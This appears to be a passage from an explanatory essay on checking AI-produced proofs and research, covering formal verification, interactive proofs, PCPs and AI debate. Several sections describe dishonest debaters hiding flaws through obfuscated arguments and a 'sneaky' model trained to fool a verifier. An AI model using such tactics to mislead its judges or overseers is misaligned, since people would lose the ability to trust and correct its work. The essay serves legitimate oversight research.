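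The same reasoning gives the value of a check that would settle whether the lemma is right. If the mathematician would otherwise use the lemma, the check helps only if the lemma is wrong, so it is worth (1 − p)L. With even odds and a loss of 5 days, that is 2.5 days, so a check that takes a week takes longer than it is worth. If the mathematician would otherwise not use the lemma, the check helps only if the lemma is right, so it is worth pV. With even odds and the loss of 380 days, that is 10 days.

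This also helps explain why 99% certainty did not satisfy people about the Kepler conjecture. If an argument relies on 100 earlier results, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 37%. Mathematicians build long chains of results, so they need each one to be almost certain, while an engineer who uses one result once can accept more doubt.

Finding p is the hard part. A sound checker makes it almost 1 for a formal proof, but people have to estimate it for a prose proof or a plan for an experiment, using the maker's record and their own or someone else's judgement.

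### A thousand proofs and one referee

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 proposed proofs, of which 100 are correct. A good referee passes 95% of the correct proofs and only 5% of the wrong ones. The referee then accepts 95 correct proofs and 45 wrong ones, so about a third of the accepted proofs are wrong. If 500 had been correct, the same referee would have accepted 475 correct proofs and 25 wrong ones, and only one in twenty accepted proofs would have been wrong.

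A second referee, like a second proof checker, would help a lot only if the two made unrelated mistakes, and a well-written wrong proof may fool both referees for the same reason.

Editors used to be able to screen out some wrong proofs before sending them to a referee, because bad mathematics usually came with bad writing. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Terence Tao says that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". AI arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong. If this led the referee to pass 20% of the 900 wrong proofs instead of 5%, the journal would accept 180 wrong proofs along with the 95 correct ones.

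Another way to improve the mix is to limit how many papers each author can submit. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, set the limit for 2027 at 20 papers per author, or one for people who have never published at a major conference in the field.

A limit on submissions should raise the share of good papers, because authors will hold back their weaker ones. It will also keep out some good work. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, writes that more and more papers in theoretical computer science (TCS) are done almost entirely by AI and are comparable in quality to those at the field's major conferences. Feige adds that AI can also make reviewing faster and better, so checking may take less work while the number of papers grows.

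### The abc conjecture after fourteen years

Let a and b be two whole numbers with no common factor, let c be their sum, and let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 16 = 21, r is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, much larger than 21. But for 3 + 125 = 128, r is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The abc conjecture is that cases like the second, where c is larger than r, are rare. More exactly, for any power greater than 1, such as 1.01, c is larger than r raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

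The dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's 2012 proof of the abc conjecture is mostly about one step, from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in the third of his papers. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix discussed it with Mochizuki in Kyoto in 2018 and left convinced that the step fails. A journal published the papers anyway. An earlier *Various and Sundry* post on Peter Woit's blog quotes Scholze's review, in which he writes that the argument for the corollary "is not a proof". Another expert, Mohamed Saïdi, reviewed the papers without mentioning the objection, and the editors later added a note directing readers to it. According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, most of the field thinks the conjecture is still open.

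In 2023 a group based at ZEN University in Japan began preparing the theory for a check in Lean. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) describes the group's July interim report. Many of the group's members can't see how the disputed step works, because the papers don't explain why two calculations should be "tautologically equivalent". The group won't say whether Mochizuki has a proof. It can't tell whether the step has a real gap or its members haven't understood the theory deeply enough.

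Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concluded that there is a gap, since the only argument anyone has offered for the step is that it is obvious. A reader replied with passages from the report in which the group disagrees with Scholze and Stix about the reason for the gap. Scholze and Stix had objected to a diagram in which two routes lead to different answers, but the group thinks Mochizuki's intended argument doesn't use that diagram. It relies instead on a condition that the group calls "not manifestly false" but cannot prove. Woit seems right that this leaves no proof, although a missing step is easier to recover from than a false one.

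Mochizuki is also working on a Lean version. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents Lean as a way to communicate the theory as well as to verify it, and includes skeleton code for the disputed step. A completed version would probably end the dispute within days.

A few people say they understand Mochizuki's proof, but they haven't convinced most other mathematicians, and no program has checked it, whereas with the Riemann hypothesis a program accepted a proof that nobody understood. If Mochizuki is right, mathematicians have been unable to rely on an important theorem for fourteen years because they couldn't check its proof, which is the kind of loss the pessimistic argument predicts. If he is wrong, their caution has kept them from building on a false proof.

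### A proof held back for five physicists

Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the million-dollar problems is to construct the theory rigorously, without approximations, and show that it has a "mass gap", which rules out particles with no mass.

OpenAI's models produced a prose proof of existence on 9 September 2026 and finished a Lean version on 16 October, according to a company statement quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October but gave the 1,147-page prose proof to a committee of five physicists, chaired by David Gross. Hindustan Times reported that the committee "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. A group of mathematicians who advise OpenAI on such releases called for the proof to be released immediately.

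The committee started with the Lean version. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said on 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking whether the Lean definitions and statements matched the standard ones and whether the Lean version agreed with the prose. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. They published the Lean code, about a million lines, but withheld the prose proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying they "do not claim to fully understand" the prose proof.

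On 25 November the committee released everything it still had, marked as unassessed. In the accompanying statement, Douglas and colleagues defended the delay. The formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to show that the theory OpenAI constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee designed stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it built on.

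A reader of Woit's blog had described this danger in October. A researcher can start from approximations to Yang–Mills theory and prove that they lead to some quantum theory, but one in which nothing interacts. The proof would be valid but would be about a different theory from the one physicists use.

Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that OpenAI's proof still falls short because it shows only that the approximations have a limit. The official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes such proofs unless other methods establish properties of that limit, such as the mass gap. Jaffe is on the committee, so its members presumably knew about this exclusion. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". Lean can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what counts as a solution to the problem.

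The committee's check was clearly useful, but keeping the material secret may not have been. OpenAI had already announced the result, so the delay mainly prevented other experts from examining the proof. Woit complains in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that misleading claims went unchallenged for a month. Within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own prose versions. If the proof had been released at once with a clear warning, which is how the committee eventually released the remaining material, others would probably have found the same problems sooner. The committee still favours a short, fixed delay, but now thinks physicists as a whole should decide the policy.

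### Judging research ideas before anyone tries them

A research proposal is harder to judge than a prose proof, because even a perfect reader can't be sure what an experiment will show. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

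The researchers often disagreed about which of two proposals was better. Before the discussions, their estimated agreement was only 53%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion among researchers who said they were confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only the clearest cases, the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated agreement on these was still only 77%.

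The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Most models did about as well as guessing, including some of the strongest at other tasks. With only 92 pairs, each result could be off by about ten percentage points. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18. When both proposals answer the same question, models seem to give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

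The test may underestimate both people and models. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The answers counted as right are only what other researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with research that people went on to do. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to 2025. Expert reviewers compared AI proposals with papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success, which fits Tao's warning that good writing is no longer much evidence of good work. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so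 the models had probably not found good ideas that people had overlooked.

### When the result can be measured

AI systems did much better at safety research when they could test their ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to bypass safeguards. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and used the score to decide what to try next.

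The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

If a model was honest 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores for each fault with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and none of it on another scored zero. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one test hidden from the agents. The best methods improved scores on the hidden test for all ten faults.

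For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the AI because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The AI's score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve their results.

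For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities. All the researchers had written papers on at least one of the faults, and presumably submitted ideas they expected to work. So experts find it hard to pick good ideas in advance, but a short training run can show which ones are bad. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers $150. If a trial is cheap, L is small, and an idea is worth trying even when p is low. Poor research taste therefore matters much less when an AI system can test 150 ideas than when each one takes a year.

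People still had to choose what to measure. When Chen and colleagues had the agents optimise for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. They also say that some of the hardest problems in AI safety, such as finding information a model has but leaves out of its answers, have no comparable tests.

### Whether a buyer can judge outsourced research

John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, who disagreed about the halting example, also disagree about whether people can judge research they have outsourced. Christiano thinks evaluating research is generally much easier than producing it, in AI alignment as in other fields. If so, people could give AI systems hard research problems and keep the good answers. Wentworth thinks people who outsource research often can't tell which answers are good.

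In the discussion of his 2022 post, Wentworth gave the example of buying the fridge that is best by his long-term values. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge was best, he couldn't check it, because he wouldn't know whether its assumptions about his values were right. In another example, a hundred workers each make one part of a product that fails. Even afterwards, a worker may not be able to tell whether their part was to blame. Wentworth also pointed out that a reader of a biology paper can look for signs of invented data, but often can't tell from the paper alone whether the result is right.

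One commenter thought it was a mistake to discuss such examples in terms of NP. Given enough computing power, you could count the solutions to a logical formula with a slow method, but nobody can describe a method for finding the best fridge. This criticism of the comparison with complexity theory is fair, but it strengthens Wentworth's point, because a faster computer wouldn't help.

Wentworth's case is strongest when buyers don't know what to ask for. Another commenter imagined a customer who orders an app with only a vague idea of what it should do. After a long discussion with the programmer, the customer may realise the app is wrong but still be unable to say what would be right. People who want an AI system to solve alignment may have the same problem, because they disagree about what a solution would look like. The disagreements among the researchers in TASTE suggest that experience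 only partly solves this problem.

On the other hand, a buyer judging a piece of work can ask for explanations, pay a rival to look for flaws, and try the work out on a small scale. They also rarely need the best answer. A fridge that keeps food cold and doesn't break down is good enough for most people, and they can find one by reading reviews. Governments and charities fund a lot of research that their staff could not do themselves, and much of it turns out to be valuable.

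A third commenter said that work a reviewer is unsure about is not very risky, because the reviewer can reject it or ask for an explanation. The risk comes from work the reviewer is wrongly sure about. The commenter expected good reviewers to make this mistake rarely, but it will become more common if AI systems get better at writing convincingly than at being right.

A buyer who refuses all unclear work avoids losses, but also gives up the value of any good work they couldn't follow, as may have happened with Mochizuki's papers. So Christiano's view only requires buyers to recognise enough good research to make outsourcing worthwhile, while accepting very little that is harmful. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that this is already possible for faults that people can measure.

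Wentworth's objection is most serious when mistakes show up only after people depend on the work. Mistakes in an argument that a very capable AI system is safe to release might show up this late, because a small trial may not reveal how the system will behave once it has more power. If the loss from a mistake is a hundred times the gain, p has to be above 99% before it makes sense to act. Researchers who agree with one another 77% of the time on the clearest cases can't provide that much confidence after ten minutes' reading.

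## Checking a long argument by examining parts of it

Suppose a proof has a million steps and one of them is wrong. Someone who reads 1,000 steps chosen at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error, and would have to read half the proof for a 50% chance. One wrong step can invalidate a proof, so we learn very little from an ordinary spot check.

Sampling works much better when errors are common. If 1% of the steps were wrong, a reader who checked 500 of them at random would find an error more than 99% of the time. Computer scientists have therefore looked for ways to rework a calculation or a proof so that a single error spreads to almost every part of it. In a 1991 paper quoted in Walfish and Blumberg's *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy wrote that this allows "a single reliable PC" to monitor "a herd of supercomputers" running unreliable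 software.

### Checking a product without multiplying

The simplest example is a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Someone has multiplied two n × n matrices (square grids of numbers), A and B, and reports that the product is C. Doing the multiplication again by the school method takes about n³ steps. Freivalds' test is much quicker:

1. Toss a coin n times to make a list r of zeros and ones.
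2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and compare the two lists.

We can check a reported product C of two n-by-n matrices A and B by choosing a list r of n numbers and comparing A(Br) with Cr. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only about n² steps, and if C is right the two results always match. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C is reported as having rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry should be 50. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51), which exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), and the test misses it.

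Each trial misses an error with probability at most 1/2. Suppose a number in column j of C is wrong. Changing the jth entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results in that number's row by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero for both values. Twenty trials miss an error at most about one time in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows, they take about 6 billion multiplications instead of a trillion. The lower bound on matrix multiplication that OpenAI proved in autumn 2026 grows faster than n², so for large matrices this check takes less computation than any method of finding the product.

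The coin tosses have to come after the other party has reported C, because a cheat who knew r in advance could make up a wrong C that passes.

### The sum-check protocol

In 1990 Lance Fortnow, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check a sum that has too many terms to add up. Their method is an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a much weaker verifier. Yael Kalai describes it in *The Power of Interactive Proof Systems* (2024). Let f be a polynomial in m variables, with all arithmetic done on remainders after division by a large prime p. The prover claims to know the sum of f's values over all possible settings of the variables to 0 or 1.

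1. The prover leaves the first variable free, adds up f over all settings of the others, and sends the result, a polynomial g₁ in one variable.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) equals the claimed total and that the degree of g₁ isn't too high. It then sends back a random number t₁.
3. The prover fixes the first variable at t₁, leaves the second free, and sends g₂. The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = g₁(t₁) and sends a random t₂.
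4. They go on like this until every variable has a random value. The verifier then calculates f at that single point and compares it with the value of the last polynomial.

For example, let f(x, y) = 3xy + x + 2y and p = 101. The four values of f are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the total is 9, but suppose the prover claims 10. The true g₁ is 5x + 2, which would give 2 + 7 = 9 and contradict the claim, so the prover sends 6x + 2 instead, which gives 2 + 8 = 10. The verifier picks t₁ = 10. The false polynomial equals 62 there and the true one 52, so the prover must now defend a second false claim. It sends 42y + 10, which gives 10 + 52 = 62. The verifier picks t₂ = 2, where this polynomial equals 94. But f(10, 2) is 74, so the verifier rejects the claim.

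A prover's false claim goes undetected only if at least one of the random numbers is a point where the false polynomial and the true one agree. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at most at d points, so the chance is at most d/p in each round and dm/p over all m rounds. With m = 100 variables, degree 3 and a prime p near 10^18, that is less than one in 10^15. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formally proves a bound of this kind.

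The protocol also applies to the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem. Write 1 for red and 0 for blue. For a triple with colours x, y and z, the expression

1 − xyz − (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z)

is 0 if all three colours are the same and 1 if they aren't. Multiplying these expressions together for all 9,472 triples gives a polynomial that equals 1 for a good colouring and 0 for any other. Its total over all 2^7,825 colourings is the number of good ones, and the theorem says that this is zero. If p is larger than 2^7,825, a positive total can't leave remainder 0. The prover's messages would then come to about 35 megabytes, compared with 200 terabytes for the solver's log.

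Nobody could carry out the prover's part of the protocol, because the first round alone requires adding up the polynomial over about 2^7,825 colourings. A SAT solver avoids most of this work by ruling out huge numbers of colourings at once, but the protocol as it stands has no way to do this.

Adi Shamir used sum-check to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier, with a small chance of error. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes everything in NP and coNP, so a conversation with the prover can convince the verifier even where most theorists expect no short certificate to exist. But according to Kalai, proving the result of a calculation that uses S units of memory takes the prover in Shamir's protocol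 at least 2^(S log S) steps. In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum found a protocol in which the prover's work is only polynomial in the size of the calculation. The verifier saves a lot of time if the calculation doesn't need too many sequential stages.

### Proofs that a checker can sample

The probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) theorem removes the need for a conversation with the prover. Anyone with an ordinary certificate for a problem in NP can rewrite it so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. Three bits are enough to catch a false proof with some fixed probability, and the number needed for 99% confidence doesn't depend on the proof's length.

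One way to do this also uses polynomials. The maker treats the proof as the values of a low-degree polynomial at certain points and writes down the polynomial's values at many other points. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point, so changing one step of the original proof changes most of the encoded version. The checker also has to test that the values it reads come from a low-degree polynomial.

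The encoding makes the proof longer. *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (Bafna, Minzer and Vyas, 2024) constructs PCPs whose length is the original proof's length multiplied by a power of that length's logarithm. The checker reads only two symbols, though each holds more than one bit. The 200-terabyte log has about 1.6 × 10^15 bits, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 50. If the power were 2, the encoded log would take up about 500 petabytes.

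The checker would not have to download the whole encoded proof. Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali showed that the maker can publish a short fingerprint of it and then reveal only the bits the checker asks for. The fingerprint stops the maker from changing the proof to suit the questions, as long as nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same fingerprint. Short proofs based on related ideas are already widely used.

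So a phone could in principle check the triples theorem. But the maker would still have to find the proof and encode it, so later checkers would benefit most.

Similar methods already exist for SAT solvers' logs, mainly for people who want to keep a proof secret. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) describes an earlier system, Zkunsat, as the first practical way to convince someone that a formula has no solution without revealing anything else about the proof. Zkunsat is less efficient than an ordinary checker, partly because it needs a separate cryptographic commitment for every intermediate deduction, so a long log uses a lot of memory. The 2026 paper's method uses less.

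All these methods require a formal statement. In the sum-check example, the verifier could calculate f(10, 2), although only 0 and 1 had any meaning as values of x and y, because it had a formula for f. You can ask a lawyer whether clause 7 of a contract is fair, but you have no formula for the lawyer's judgement that you could evaluate at other points. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are false for calculations that can consult an arbitrary black box, and human judgement is a black box in this sense.

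### Debate between two models

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* to use a second AI model in place of the mathematics. Two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

In one example from Irving and colleagues, two models debate where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, not compare everything about Alaska and Bali. This works if both models always make their best argument, because then whichever loses the last point deserves to lose the debate. It also depends on their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute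 a lie. They say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

In their theorem, the judge is a polynomial-time program. Alone, it can solve the problems in P. If one model supplies answers for the judge to check, it can solve the problems in NP. If two models with unlimited computing power argue for a polynomial number of rounds, and both play perfectly, the judge can solve every problem in PSPACE.

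Suppose two models debate how many primes there are below 1,000, and a judge has to decide which is right. The correct count is 168, with 95 below 500 and 73 above. A model that claims 169 must give a wrong count for at least one of the halves, and its opponent says which. They divide that half in two and repeat. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For the primes below 10^100, 333 rounds would be enough, and the judge could still test the final number easily. But the opponent has to know the right count at each stage, and the best known method would take roughly 10^50 steps to find it, which is too many to carry out.

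If the argument is a formal proof that already exists, the debaters need much less computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, describe a debate in which one model writes down the result of every elementary operation in a calculation, and the other points to one that is wrong. The judge looks up that operation's output and its two inputs. For a calculation with s operations, the judge reads at most

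log₂ s + 3

bits. If checking the triples proof takes 10^18 operations, that is 63 bits, and 60 of them are just the location of the disputed operation.

This saves the judge a great deal of checking, but if the second model reports no error, the judge has to trust that it searched properly and would have reported any error it found. A program can already check every step of a formal proof without a second model, so debate adds little there. Debate is more interesting for arguments that only people can judge.

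### When neither debater can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with people as the debaters and judges, using physics questions. They dealt with several tricks by changing the rules. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant. For AI models, they proposed saving a copy of the model when it made the statement, so that the opponent could question the copy later. The copy wouldn't have information about which part of the argument the opponent had since attacked, so it couldn't adjust its answer accordingly.

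They found no fix for another problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater chose a sub-claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. The debater then defended that sub-claim with another chosen in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater was either defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer easily. Both debaters knew there was a mistake somewhere, but finding it meant going over the whole argument.

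Factoring is a simple example. RSA-2048 is the product of two large, unknown primes. Suppose a dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor smaller than itself, and splits this into two claims: there is none below some number X, and there is none above X. The honest debater can quickly show that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the claims must be false. But working out which one would be a step towards factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits that range again, and the debate will almost certainly end at a small range that contains no factor.

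The honest debater can say "there's a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it", but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct argument, and the judge can't easily tell the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would fool anyone in practice, because the honest debater could explain why factors are so much harder to find than mistakes in the proof of a primality test. They could find no similar reply to the physics arguments.

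Experts are vulnerable to this because their real reasons for believing something are often not an argument a layperson could follow. A physicist may know from experience that an answer is wrong but be unable to find the bad step in someone else's forty-step derivation. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many of them. In both cases, checking steps chosen at random would also have worked.

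### Writing everything out, or estimating

In doubly-efficient debate, the first model has to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The second model checks every step and names one it disputes, and the judge examines only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win without much more computing than the task itself requires, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

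That number may still be large, because people disagree. In one example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a clear flaw. The model must estimate what fraction of people would agree about the flaw, say three-quarters. If the other model objects, the judge puts the question to human raters. With the constants in the published protocol, settling a single objection would take about 20 million answers, even for an argument that doesn't magnify small errors in these estimates. The theorem only requires the number to be fixed. The Lean version uses different constants, and a practical protocol could presumably use far fewer answers.

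A more basic limit is that writing everything out may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument can be short in a form an AI model can judge, but far too long for the model to produce in a form people can judge.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the argument short by letting the critic express uncertainty. One model, the prover, splits its claim into a few sub-claims. The critic, a second model called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the models repeat the process with that sub-claim. A person judges the last sub-claim. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the probabilities are, but only if it was right about the direction of the error.

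Suppose the prover hides one false sub-claim among ten, and neither model knows which it is. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The sub-claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is only ten percentage points off. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more sub-claims in the next round, the estimate will be about one point off. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

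The general guarantee requires a lot of computation because the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each stage. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

An honest prover can win only if it knows the answer to every sub-claim and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If a correct argument isn't stable, the estimator can still defeat it by being slightly doubtful about many sub-claims.

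This rules out much of mathematics. If all T steps of a proof have to be right, and the prover keeps splitting the proof in half, then ρ is 2 and the number of stages, d, is log₂ T. An honest prover's guaranteed reward, 1/ρ^(d+1), is then 1/(2T). Making the estimator accurate enough for a reward this small to matter would take more work than checking all T steps. The method is better suited to conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence.

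The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and then became co-authors, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. The main theorem about doubly-efficient debate has a formal proof in Lean.

Debate also assumes that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this unrealistic and ask when a single model is enough. One answer is when the conclusion is robust, meaning it would not change if a small share of the human judgements behind it did. If that share is 1%, their best protocol needs a constant multiple of 100 checks, however many judgements the argument uses. They suggest making arguments more robust by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer.

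No protocol can check every argument by examining only parts of it. If an argument is fragile, meaning that its conclusion depends on every judgement in it, the verifier has to check them all. Arguments are much easier to check if they are formal or robust, and hardest to check if they are both informal and fragile. An argument that a powerful AI system is safe could easily be of this last kind, if a mistake in any one of its thousand steps could invalidate it.

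### Experiments with debate and critique

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. Two debaters argued for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not alter. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

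Experiments with debates about texts have had mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people didn't help others answer hard questions about a text. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) gave human debaters more time and let them show the judge quotations from a story that the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that debate stopped being effective when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

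Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success with AI debaters in a similar test. People who judged the debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. Weaker AI models reached 76% as judges, compared with 48% without help. In both experiments, though, the judge's main handicap was not having read the story, and a genuine quotation supplies some of the missing information, as a genuine pixel does. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tried tasks where the judge had all the same information as the debaters. In those tasks, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

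In another 2024 experiment, David Rein trained models to debate about code in front of judges who had never programmed. The results were mostly negative. This setup is closer to the worry about advanced AI, that the judge can see everything but can't follow it. The models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the failures may not recur with newer ones. But better models may be better at misleading a judge.

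Having an AI model point out flaws is simpler than holding a whole debate. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, describes a way to measure whether these critiques help evaluators. Researchers take a real answer and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They show each evaluator one version, with or without the AI's critique, and see whether the evaluator finds the flaw. In a test with summaries, people who read AI critiques found more flaws, whether a model or a person had written the summary, though the effect was fairly small. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that an AI assistant might learn to spot signs of tampering instead of the flaw.

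Another approach is to train models to write solutions that are easy to check. In a prover-verifier game, a small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model is trained in two roles, a "helpful" one that writes correct solutions the verifier accepts and a "sneaky" one that writes incorrect solutions the verifier accepts. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried this on primary-school maths problems. During training, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at judging the helpful model's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky model's. When the researchers rewarded the model only for correct final answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions became harder for people to check.

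## Training AI on tasks whose answers can be checked

The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument is that nobody can train AI to produce good solutions that people can't check. But people hardly ever check the answers when they train a model to do mathematics. A program does it, using a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward is a score that an automatic check gives to the model's answer. A common version of the method works like this:

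1. Give the model a problem and have it write several attempts, say eight. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. Run the checker on each attempt. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score, and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are.
4. Adjust the model so that attempts with a positive result become more likely and attempts with a negative result become less likely.
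5. Repeat with new problems.

If only one of the eight attempts passes, that attempt gets about 2.5 and each failure gets about −0.35. If six pass, each success gets only 0.54. So a rare success on a hard problem changes the model much more than another success on an easy one. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) describes a small training run of 300 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem, which makes 76,800 attempts to check. At one second each, a single processor could check them all in a day, whereas a referee who spent a day on each would need 210 years.

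### The verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law", which is that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify, and that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on. Here is how four kinds of work measure up:

| Condition | Lean proof | Final numerical answer | Prose proof | Research plan |
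|---|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is good | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Often not |
| A check takes seconds | Usually | Yes | Only with an AI grader | No |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Only with AI graders | Rarely |
| The check tracks quality closely | Yes, for the statement as written | For the answer, not the reasoning | Partly | Poorly |
| One can rank the solutions | No, only pass or fail | No, only right or wrong | Yes, with partial credit | Yes, but experts disagree |

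Preparation can improve a task's position in this table. A competition problem is easy to check with an answer key, and a program is easier to check once someone has written good tests for it. Researchers can also use Lean to give feedback on parts of a proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a method that rewards the individual steps Lean accepts, so the model can learn even from a failed proof. The method also rewards complete proofs, since a step can be valid without helping to prove the theorem.

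Wei's main evidence for the law is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, nearly all of which have answers that are easy to verify. But Wei also points out that a benchmark is unlikely to become popular if its answers are hard to verify. Most solved benchmarks would therefore have easily verified answers even if ease of verification made no difference to training, so they are weak evidence for the law.

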